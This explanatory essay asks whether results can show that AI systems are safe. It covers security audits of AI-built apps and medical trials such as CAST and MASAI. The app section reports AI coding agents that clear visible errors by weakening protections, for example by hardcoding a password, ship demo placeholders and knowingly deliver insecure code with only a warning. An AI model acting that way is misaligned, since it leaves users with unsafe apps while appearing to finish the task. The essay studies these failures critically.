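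### What a stranger can get from a working app

Suppose a dog groomer asks Lovable for an app with a login page and a list of her customers. The AI system writes a web page and sets up a table in a Supabase database. The table has one row per customer, with a name, phone number, email address, home address and a note, such as "key under the blue pot".

She tries out the app, and everything works. It refuses a wrong password, accepts the right one and shows the customer list. She adds a customer, logs out and logs in again, and the customer is still there. When she logs out and types the address of the list page directly, the app sends her back to the login page.

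The list appears because the page in her browser sends the database a request for the customer table. Each request includes a key that identifies the app. The key isn't secret, since every visitor's browser downloads it with the page. Supabase's *Aikido*, a listing for a security product, explains that this is normal and that the data's safety depends on *row-level security*, a set of rules inside the database about who may read or change which row. A rule for the groomer's table might allow only the account that created a row to read it. Anyone else who requested the table would then get an empty list.

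If the AI left the rule out and the table accepts anonymous requests, a stranger can read the customer table without a password. They can find the database's address and key in the page's code and request the table directly, and the database will return every row. The login page doesn't stop them because it controls only what the page displays. If the table also accepts anonymous changes, they can change or delete customer records.

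The groomer cannot discover this by clicking through the app as its owner, because the rule affects only requests from people who shouldn't have access. Her own requests return the same rows with or without it, so the safe app and the leaking app look identical to her.

If customers have their own accounts in the app, the builder could log in as an invented customer and check whether other people's details appear. That is a better test, but it can still miss the fault. If the page requests only the invented customer's rows, the screen looks right even if the database would send other customers' rows to anyone who requested them.

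Her complaints may even make things worse. She notices when a rule is too strict because her list comes up empty, but nothing looks wrong when a rule is too loose. She therefore asks the AI to fix only the errors that lock people out, and the quickest fix is often to loosen the rules.

Row-level security can also expose data unexpectedly because its rules apply to rows, not columns, as Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) explains. A club's app that shows every member's username and photo must let everyone read those rows. If the same table contains email addresses, anyone can request those too, even though the page never displays them.

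### An audit of 200 live apps

To find out how common such faults are, Deng and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Lovable and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leave in the projects they work on. They found 74,800 projects and removed tutorials and projects that were trivial or enormous. They then kept only the 9,041 apps that an AI had started and in which AI had written at least 90% of the lines and made at least 90% of the changes. These criteria don't show whether anybody read the code, so the sample may include professionals who reviewed the AI's work.

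About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the live apps at random. Two AI coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited every app and produced 11,150 reports of suspected flaws. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site where it could, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined each of these independently and counted it only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

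Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. Of the vulnerabilities, 65.77% were rated high or critical, an average of about four per app. Faulty access control, which includes missing row-level security, affected 64% of the apps. In 54%, an attacker could insert commands disguised as ordinary input, and 51.5% had faults in how they checked who was logging in.

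The 91% includes apps whose only flaw was minor, and all the apps came from people who had published their code, so private projects may differ. The audit may also have missed flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 apps without seeing the reports and found nothing that the method had overlooked, but by the Rule of Three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an app made deliberately insecure for security training.

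### How the faults get in

Deng and colleagues then read the faulty code, its history and the comments around it, and sorted the 1,186 vulnerabilities into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server | 658 |
| Demo-oriented design | The AI builds something that looks finished, with a dummy in place of the real protection | 174 |
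| Incomplete change propagation | The AI protects one part of the app but not others that need the same protection | 110 |
| Function-fix side effects | The AI clears a visible error by weakening a protection | 100 |
| User-dependent security | The AI relies on the user to do something, such as keeping backup files out of a public folder, that the user doesn't know about | 72 |
| Forgotten obligations | The AI marks a protection as something to add later and never adds it | 50 |
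| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist, and the protection fails silently | 13 |
| Insecure instructions | The instructions call for something unsafe and the AI builds it | 9 |

More than half of the vulnerabilities involve hidden security rules. A user who has never heard of row-level security won't ask for it, and the app looks the same to her without it.

Asking an AI agent to fix a visible error can lead it to create a new flaw. In one project, the agent ran into a login error from Supabase and got around it by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code. The error went away, so the user had good reason to think the problem was solved.

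Code that calls a nonexistent function usually crashes, so the user complains and the AI repairs it. The hallucinations that Deng and colleagues found caused no obvious error. One app called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the surrounding code caught the failure and went on storing secrets without effective encryption. Repeated use and repair remove the faults that users notice but leave the hidden ones, so an app can come to run very smoothly without becoming any safer.

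Still, an ordinary user could have caught some of these flaws. One app never checked passwords, and the AI had left a note to add the check later. Its owner would have found this out by typing a wrong password. People tend to test whether an app does what they want, and they would learn more if they also spent ten minutes trying to misuse it.

### Better prompts and better tools

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a user can avoid these flaws by asking differently or using a better tool. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. They did this three times for each vulnerability in each of eight setups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The standard setup used a mid-range OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and the sort of short request a non-expert would write, and each of the other seven changed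 one thing about it.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
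| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The most effective change takes a few words and no technical knowledge. Detailed technical instructions made security much worse, apparently because the agents followed them literally and relied less on their own judgement. The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one.

Cutting the failure rate per feature from the standard 25.7% to 11% is a large improvement, but it may not make a whole app safe. If an app had six features and each independently had an 11% chance of introducing a flaw, about half of such apps would have at least one. At 25.7%, about five in six would. These figures are only illustrations, since the 70 tasks were ones on which AI had already gone wrong once, and flaws in the same app are unlikely to be independent.

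In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent mentioned the security risk in its log but still delivered the insecure code. Often it left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw. A user who read the warnings could have asked for a fix, but people who vibe code as Karpathy described it don't read them.

SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, consists of 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. One set of tests checks whether each feature works, and another checks whether it is secure. The coding agent SWE-agent, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Someone who tried out the features would have accepted all the working ones, about five in six of which were insecure.

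That model is now old, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark is also deliberately hard, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests that had led human programmers to write vulnerable code. The 10.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how models do on ordinary features. Deng and colleagues point out that such benchmarks test additions to existing software, whereas a vibe coder usually has the AI design the whole app.

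### Scans of live databases

Two security firms looked for exposed data on a much larger scale in 2026, without auditing any code. In November the Hamburg firm Crissy Field published an analysis of Lovable projects, done with the newspaper Handelsblatt. According to the summary in *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026), the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages and examined the 34,545 that stored their data with Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 of those sent entries containing email addresses.

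Many of the 24,664 entries are surely meant to be public. A bakery's website, for example, has to send its list of cakes to people who haven't logged in. Some of the email addresses are public contact details or test data. Crissy Field says that the 30% of sites with email addresses is not a confirmed rate of leaks, and that its sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps. The firm sells security reviews, so it has an interest in finding problems. But some of what it found was clearly never meant for strangers, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and over 200,000 chat messages from a forum.

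UpGuard's study, published in September, covered sites that use Supabase, whether people or AI had built them. Antipov (2026) describes the method in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to lock the database"). The researchers collected about 300,000 web domains, took the public key from each site's code where they could find it, and used it to request a table called "users". If no such table existed, the database's reply sometimes included the name of another table they could read. They found 16,326 readable databases, or about 5% of the domains. They judged, mostly from column names, that 9,104 of these held personal data. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* repeats that count.

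UpGuard looked more closely at a few. A service for people moving to Canada had exposed almost 5,000 client records, including 884 passwords stored as plain text. A parking company had exposed details of more than 100,000 customers, including their number plates, visits and staff notes about them. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* ("more than 16,000 Supabase databases expose personal data") (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents for the problem. However, a scan of this kind can't establish what share of the leaking sites AI had built.

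UpGuard's 5% and the 91% from Deng and colleagues can both be right because they measure different things, and neither is the chance that strangers can read the groomer's customer list. UpGuard tried one kind of request on each site and would have missed a leaking table with an unusual name. Deng and colleagues searched the complete code of each app for flaws of every kind.

### Do human programmers do any better?

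People exposed databases long before the term "vibe coding" existed. Willison (2024) describes a team that scanned for badly configured databases on Firebase, a Google service similar to Supabase. The team found over 124 million unprotected records across 900 apps, including 20 million passwords. It wrote to the owners, but only 24% fixed the problem. Mobile apps had the same problem. Check Point Research's *mobile app developers misconfiguration of third party services* describes how researchers could get passengers' names, phone numbers, locations and chats with drivers by sending a single request to the database of T'Leva, a taxi app.

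Neither case gives a rate to compare with those for AI-built apps, because we don't know how many apps didn't leak. Deng and colleagues had no control group of human-written apps either. They found faulty access control in 64% of the apps they studied, and they cite a figure of 3.74% from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks security flaws. But they warn against comparing the two directly, because OWASP's data come from different kinds of software and different methods of detection. A fair comparison would put human-written apps of similar size and age through the same audit. Until somebody does this, nobody can say with confidence whether vibe coding is worse than hiring an inexpensive freelancer, or by how much.

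The missing baseline matters a great deal for choosing between an AI and a freelancer, and for deciding how much to blame the AI. It matters less for the claim that anyone can see whether an app works, because an app that leaks data looks fine to its owner whoever wrote it. Someone who hires a good programmer is paying partly for protections whose absence she could not have noticed.

### Lovable's dispute over responsibility

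In May 2025 the missing protections in Lovable's apps received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. According to the official description in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), inadequate row-level security in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let attackers who had not logged in read or change any database table of the sites it generated. The entry has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It includes a note that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. When Handelsblatt confronted Lovable with the later findings, the company called them an industry-wide problem.

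Lovable has a point, because only the owner can say for certain whether a table should be public, like a list of cakes, or private, like a list of customers. But to exercise her responsibility for the app's security, she would have to know that row-level security exists, find out whether her app has it, and judge whether the rules are right. Lovable offers its service to people who cannot do this. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and capability, and recommend that agents refuse to finish a task while a known risk remains.

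### Checking an app without reading its code

The best reply in defense of judging by results is that the groomer has looked at too few of them. She has seen only what the app does for her. If she could also see what it does for a stranger, she could judge that too without reading any code.

Several tools now let people check an app's security without reading its code. With RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe*, the owner pastes in the app's web address. The tool finds the public key in the page's code, as an attacker would, and tries to read one row from each table. The scan usually takes less than ten seconds. If it reports that strangers can read the table of customers, she can see without training that this is wrong. She may be better placed than the scanner to judge, since it has no information about which tables she meant to publish.

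Some of the protection no longer depends on the app's owner. Cornelißen reports that Lovable runs a quick scan whenever a user publishes an app, though the user has to start the more thorough one. Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables created through its control panel. In 2026 it also stopped automatically opening new tables to outside requests, first in new projects and then, from 30 October, in existing ones. These defaults probably do more good than any advice to users, because they protect people who have never heard of the problem.

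Both remedies have gaps. Existing tables keep their old permissions, and Antipov warns that tables created by AI agents may bypass the control panel's safeguards. RowShield's free scan can apply only two of its nine rules, because it has no access to the database's own rules. Suppose the groomer's database lets anyone open an account, and anyone with an account can read every customer's record. The scan doesn't log in, so it can't read the records and reports no problem, but a stranger who signs up can read them all.

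An expert can read the database's access rules directly. In *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security*, Naryzhnykh (2026) describes how he does this when he takes over apps made with Lovable and similar builders. This finds loose rules that an outside scan would miss, but not flaws elsewhere in the app, such as the unchecked password.

### Apps that an owner can judge by using them

None of this matters much for a couple who vibe-code a seating plan for their wedding, or for a student who makes a flashcard app that runs only on her own laptop. If the seating plan puts two people in one chair, the couple will see it. Nobody else's data is at stake, and a stranger who got in would learn only where the guests are sitting. It is sensible to try tools like these and keep them if they work, and paying for a code audit would be a waste of money. This is close to the weekend use that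 Karpathy had in mind.

However, the user must be able to judge the tool's results. If the same couple vibe-code an income tax calculator, it can be private and secure and still get a deduction wrong. They should test it on a past return for which they already know the correct answer.

A working app also has to be as private as its user believes. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable and similar tools, including about 5,000 that contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps. An employee could easily build a tool for internal use and never learn that it was on Google. She could quickly check whether it was public by opening its address in a private browser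 window without logging in.

Small tools also grow. The groomer might start with an app that only lists prices and holds nothing to steal, then add customers' addresses a year later because it has worked so well. Its good record as a price list is no evidence that it can keep addresses safe. Crissy Field recommends a security review before customer data goes into an app, and another after any major change.

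## Recovery from illness as evidence that a treatment works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

The philosopher Alex John London gave these examples in 2019. Hinton's defenders say that medicine is already full of black boxes, but London goes further and argues that medical explanations are often less reliable than medical results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of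 vitamin A got cancer and died more often than those who didn't. About half the drugs that reach the last stage of testing before approval fail it, although there is usually a plausible theory of why they should work.

London concludes that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get a system they can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him calling a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

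But London's evidence comes from controlled trials, not patients' impressions. A woman who had a radical mastectomy and lived had every reason to credit the operation, and so did her surgeon. London would limit an AI system to the specific tasks it has been tested on. Before hospitals adopt it, he wants a trial that compares patients' outcomes with the system to their outcomes under current care. The cardiologist Eric Topol takes much the same position in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, arguing that if such trials support a system, doctors should use it even if they have no idea why it works.

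### Why one recovery proves little

Suppose 80% of people with a certain chest infection get better within two weeks without treatment, and 1,000 people with the infection drink a herbal tea that does nothing. About 800 will recover in that time, and they will remember being ill, drinking the tea and getting well. They are more likely to recommend the tea than the 200 who are still ill.

Doctors knew about this problem in the nineteenth century. The *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* includes the proposition that when a disease tends to clear up by itself, "the proportion of recoveries is not a test" of a treatment. The speaker agreed, but he still defended bloodletting for pneumonia because he did not think anyone had shown that severe pneumonia clears up by itself.

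Even when a remedy works, one recovery is weak evidence for it. Suppose the tea raises the recovery rate from 80% to 85%, and someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the tea works this well or not at all. Seeing one person recover should raise their probability that it works from 50% to 51.5%.

Telling the two rates apart takes a surprisingly large number of people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the recovery rates without and with the remedy, the number needed in each group is roughly

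*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.80 and 0.85, the formula gives about 900 people per group. If the tea helped only half as much, each group would need about 3,800.

Even without natural recovery, a useless treatment can seem to work, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst. Suppose a man's back pain is equally likely on any day to be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 out of 10, and he takes a pill only when it reaches 7. If the pill does nothing, his pain the next day will still be lower four times out of five and never higher, and on average it will have dropped by two points. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Real pain lingers from one day to the next, so the drop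 takes longer.

Expecting to feel better can also make people feel better, or at least say that they do, particularly with pain and nausea (the *placebo response*). And many patients take several treatments at once. Someone who starts an antibiotic on Monday and a supplement on Tuesday, and feels better on Friday, can't tell which one helped.

A controlled trial deals with all these problems. Researchers divide the patients at random, give one group the treatment and the other a lookalike placebo or the usual care, and compare the results. Natural recovery and regression to the mean occur in both groups, and the placebo response does too if nobody knows who is getting what. If the groups are large, patients taking other medicines are split about evenly between them. A difference too big to be chance must then come from the treatment, and researchers can establish this without knowing how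 the treatment works.

Some treatments are so effective that nobody needs a trial. Before insulin, type 1 diabetes killed nearly every child who had it, so doctors in 1922 were right to be convinced when a few starving children regained their strength. If 1% of patients recover unaided and 80% recover with a treatment, a single recovery is 80 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A recovery is much weaker evidence when most patients would recover anyway. The argument for judging by results is therefore strongest in medicine when an illness has a nearly certain course and the treatment plainly changes it, which isn't true of most illnesses and treatments.

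### Pierre Louis counts the dead

Recoveries helped keep bloodletting in use for centuries. The James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* reports that France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833. The influential Parisian doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and that leeches on the skin over the inflamed organ would help.

Another doctor in Paris, Pierre Louis, doubted this and went through his case records. He picked 77 patients who had been in perfect health before catching the same well-defined form of pneumonia. Doctors had bled all of them, so he compared those bled early with those bled late. According to *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, which reviewed his work in the nineteenth century, 18 of the 41 patients bled in the first four days died (44%), compared with nine of the 36 first bled between the fifth and ninth days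 (25%). Louis found this "startling and apparently absurd".

He also found that patients bled early were ill for three fewer days on average. A doctor who mainly noticed how soon his patients' illness ended could easily have concluded that early bleeding was better.

Louis's comparison has serious weaknesses. Every patient in it was bled. Anyone first bled on the fifth day had already survived four days of pneumonia, though Louis looked for differences in the severity of symptoms and found none. He admitted that the group bled on the first day had nearly twice as many patients over fifty as the group bled later, which must have affected the deaths. Modern reanalysis gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The figures make it unlikely that early bleeding saved lives, but they don't prove that it killed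 people. Louis concluded only that bleeding was of limited use, and he continued to recommend it in severe cases.

Louis describes a better test in *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835). He imagines an epidemic in which 500 patients, "taken indiscriminately", get one treatment and 500 others get another.

Counting recoveries can do more harm than good when the groups compared are not alike. Wunderlich's *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857) gives five years of figures from a clinic in Leipzig. Of 47 pneumonia patients whom doctors there had bled, three died (6.4%). Of 76 who lost no blood, 13 died (17.1%). The doctors chose whom to bleed and may well have spared the frail, which could explain why bleeding appears to have cut deaths by more than 60%. The paper also reports a low death rate, 7.9%, among everyone who lost blood for any reason,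 including nosebleeds and menstruation. Age may account for some of this, since menstruating women are not old and old people are the most likely to die of pneumonia.

### Heart drugs that worked and killed people

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and doctors in the 1980s had good reason to think that these sometimes led to sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and anyone could confirm this from a recording of the patient's heart. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, describes how doctors came to prescribe such drugs widely because they believed the drugs would save lives. Doctors were using the extra beats as a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for the result they cared about.

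The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this belief in 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors at 27 centres first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only those who responded were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the improvement that doctors were looking for.

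In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. According to the final count in Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated.

No patient could have seen that the drugs were causing deaths, and hardly any doctor could. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 0.7 deaths over those ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. When a man who has had a heart attack dies suddenly, people naturally blame his heart rather than his pills. The survivors had recordings that seemed to show the treatment was working. The investigators couldn't explain why the drugs caused so many deaths, but they didn't need an explanation to know that patients should stop taking them.

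Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. According to Leefmann, Jeremy Howick treats CAST as proof that doctors should trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out the drug companies' role. Before the drugs reached the market, the companies and the US regulator, the FDA, held a conference on whether approval trials should measure deaths or only extra heartbeats. A cardiologist with company support led the panel, set the agenda and headed off criticism of the theory. The FDA accepted extra heartbeats as the measure, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing them didn't guarantee any benefit.

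Both accounts can be true. The theory was wrong, and people with money at stake used it to help get a cheap proxy accepted. Holman's point is more troubling for anyone who wants to judge by results, because whoever chooses which result to count can strongly influence the conclusion.

### The asthma patients who looked safe

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which scored 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5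 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Another model in the project consisted of rules that people could read. One of its rules was that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

In the records, patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Without it, they would have been in much greater danger. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people with asthma, depriving them of the care that had kept their death rate low.

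Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so a model that rated them high-risk would have scored worse.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but could not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got prompt care, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate risk score for each fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, plus scores for a few pairs of facts, and doctors can view each score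 as a graph. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) concludes that even a model trained on a million patients that scores 0.95 isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

London instead argues that the model correctly predicted who was likely to die *given the usual care*, which was the question its data could answer. In his view, the mistake was using it to judge who would be safe without that care. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) makes the same diagnosis and criticises repairing such a model by changing its asthma score by hand. The repaired model looks more sensible, but every other patient's score also reflects the care that patient received. London recommends testing a model on the actual decision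 it will inform and using it only for that decision.

He is right about the cause, but in this case his remedy could have been dangerous. A trial that sent home the patients whom the model classified as low-risk might have revealed the problem through the deaths of people with asthma. Somebody found it by reading one line of a rule, without putting patients at risk. Looking inside a model can't replace a trial, since a rule may look sensible and still be wrong, but it can show that a trial would be dangerous.

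A similar fault appeared in hospitals. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a 2021 investigation of a widely sold model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test, so a doctor might learn nothing new from a correct warning.

### Accurate systems and healthier patients

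Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine uses many treatments nobody can explain. Their main objection to London is that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because a doctor has to act on its output. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake, or because they can't understand it, even when it does better than they do.

Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose a black-box system is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. Their decisions will be right in 87.5% of cases. If a readable system is right only 90% of the time but doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten, they will be right in 89%. (This assumes that the doctors are no better than chance at picking out the cases where the system is wrong.)

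Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth, especially for data neatly organized as lists of meaningful facts. The results on the pneumonia records support her view, since the readable model of Caruana and colleagues scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a much less readable method. It is less clear whether the same holds for images such as mammograms, although Rudin points to some successes there too.

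The objection is a good argument against judging a system by its accuracy, but not against judging it by its results. It concerns what happened to the patients, and London wants trials that measure that. The remaining dispute is mostly about what hospitals should prefer when nobody has run such a trial. In that case, if two systems are about equally accurate, it is hard to see why anyone should choose the one they can't understand.

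### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

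Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* points out that a woman who goes for screening notices no difference. She has the same examination, and in most cases she hears that the radiologists found nothing. She feels as well as she did before, and if they missed a cancer, she will keep feeling well until it grows.

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers (6.4 per thousand women instead of 5.0) and had 44% less reading to do. It took a great many women to establish the increase in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the increase was still just short of statistical significance after the first 80,033 participants.

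Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support (82 cancers) and 1.76 per thousand without it (93 cancers).

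The trial doesn't show that AI prevented 12% of the missed cancers. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction nonsignificant. By the formula used for the herbal tea, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to distinguish a rate of 1.55 per thousand from 1.76.

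MASAI addressed an easier question, whether screening with AI is not much worse than standard screening. The researchers decided beforehand that AI screening would pass if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than the standard one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening passed narrowly. This result is valuable because AI screening also saves nearly half the reading in a specialty that is short of staff.

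In the trial, screening with AI also detected more of the known cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. But these figures include harmless cancers, so a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more women benefited. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per thousand. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after the two years, or never. The European panel thinks they mostly represent a real benefit, because they were largely small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. It may well be right, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women were better off.

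Nobody had to trace the network's arithmetic to learn this. The trial tested the AI and the radiologists together, which answers Hatherley's worry about how doctors respond but also means it doesn't show that the AI could safely read mammograms alone.

*England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (The Citizen, 2026) reports on another trial, which began in November at 30 sites. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether acting on an AI system's prediction helps, not just whether the prediction is accurate. It studied women whose mammograms looked normal but whom the system rated as high-risk. "Early detection failure" was more than five times rarer among those who had an extra MRI scan.

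### An AI-designed drug

A drug designed by AI is easier to test than an AI system, because the AI has no role once the drug is designed. The molecule is the same for every patient, and doctors can test it like any other drug.

The most advanced example is rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The company used AI both to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

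In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. For 12 weeks, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug. The main purpose was to check safety. Across the three dose groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and some stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.

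This is promising but far from conclusive. Calculated from the published confidence intervals, the 95% interval for the difference between those two groups runs from about −11 to 248 millilitres, which just includes zero. Patients could not have told whether the treatment had helped them, because those on placebo lost so little lung function in 12 weeks that anyone whose breathing held steady might have done as well on placebo.

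Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the start of the final stage of testing in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first patient's dose on 9 September. Nobody will know whether rentosertib works until the trial produces results. About half of the drugs that reach this stage fail.

Also in September, Insilico Medicine published *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). Its claim of possible age reversal rests on six "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the body. These estimates are a proxy, as the extra heartbeats were in CAST. A drug might make someone's proteins look younger without helping them breathe better or live longer.

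### What a patient can take from a trial

Trials like these need hundreds or thousands of patients, a way of assigning them at random, and years of follow-up. Health services, universities and drug companies can organise this, but patients and most doctors can't on their own. Companies pay for many trials and profit from good results, so it helps when researchers have to state publicly in advance what they will measure, as they did for MASAI. Evaluation also has to continue after approval. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, told Undark that people should worry more about how often medical AI programs raise false alarms and miss cases over time than about whether they are black boxes.

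A patient can use a trial's results without statistical training, much as the patient in Hinton's example can compare two surgeons' cure rates. She can ask her doctor what the researchers compared the treatment with, and whether they measured an outcome she cares about, such as survival or easier breathing. She should also ask whether the people in the trial were like her. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's warning about flecainide to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial didn't cover.

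For a few complaints she can even run a controlled trial on herself. Suppose she has frequent heartburn and wants to know whether a remedy helps. A pharmacist could prepare identical-looking capsules for five pairs of weeks. In each pair, she takes the remedy one week and a placebo the other, in an order decided by a coin toss. She writes down how she feels and learns the order only at the end. If the remedy is useless, the chance that she will feel better in the remedy week all five times is one in 32, or about 3%. This works only if the complaint keeps coming back and the remedy acts quickly and wears off quickly. She can't use it to find out whether a drug will prevent a heart attack, or whether the radiologist missed something on her mammogram.

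## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

Researchers can test a drug on thousands of people before a patient has to decide whether to take it. But someone who wakes with a terrible headache and asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital has to judge the answer before she can see its results. She may not find out afterwards whether the advice was good, because most headaches pass whatever people do about them. Medical advice is often a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after using it.

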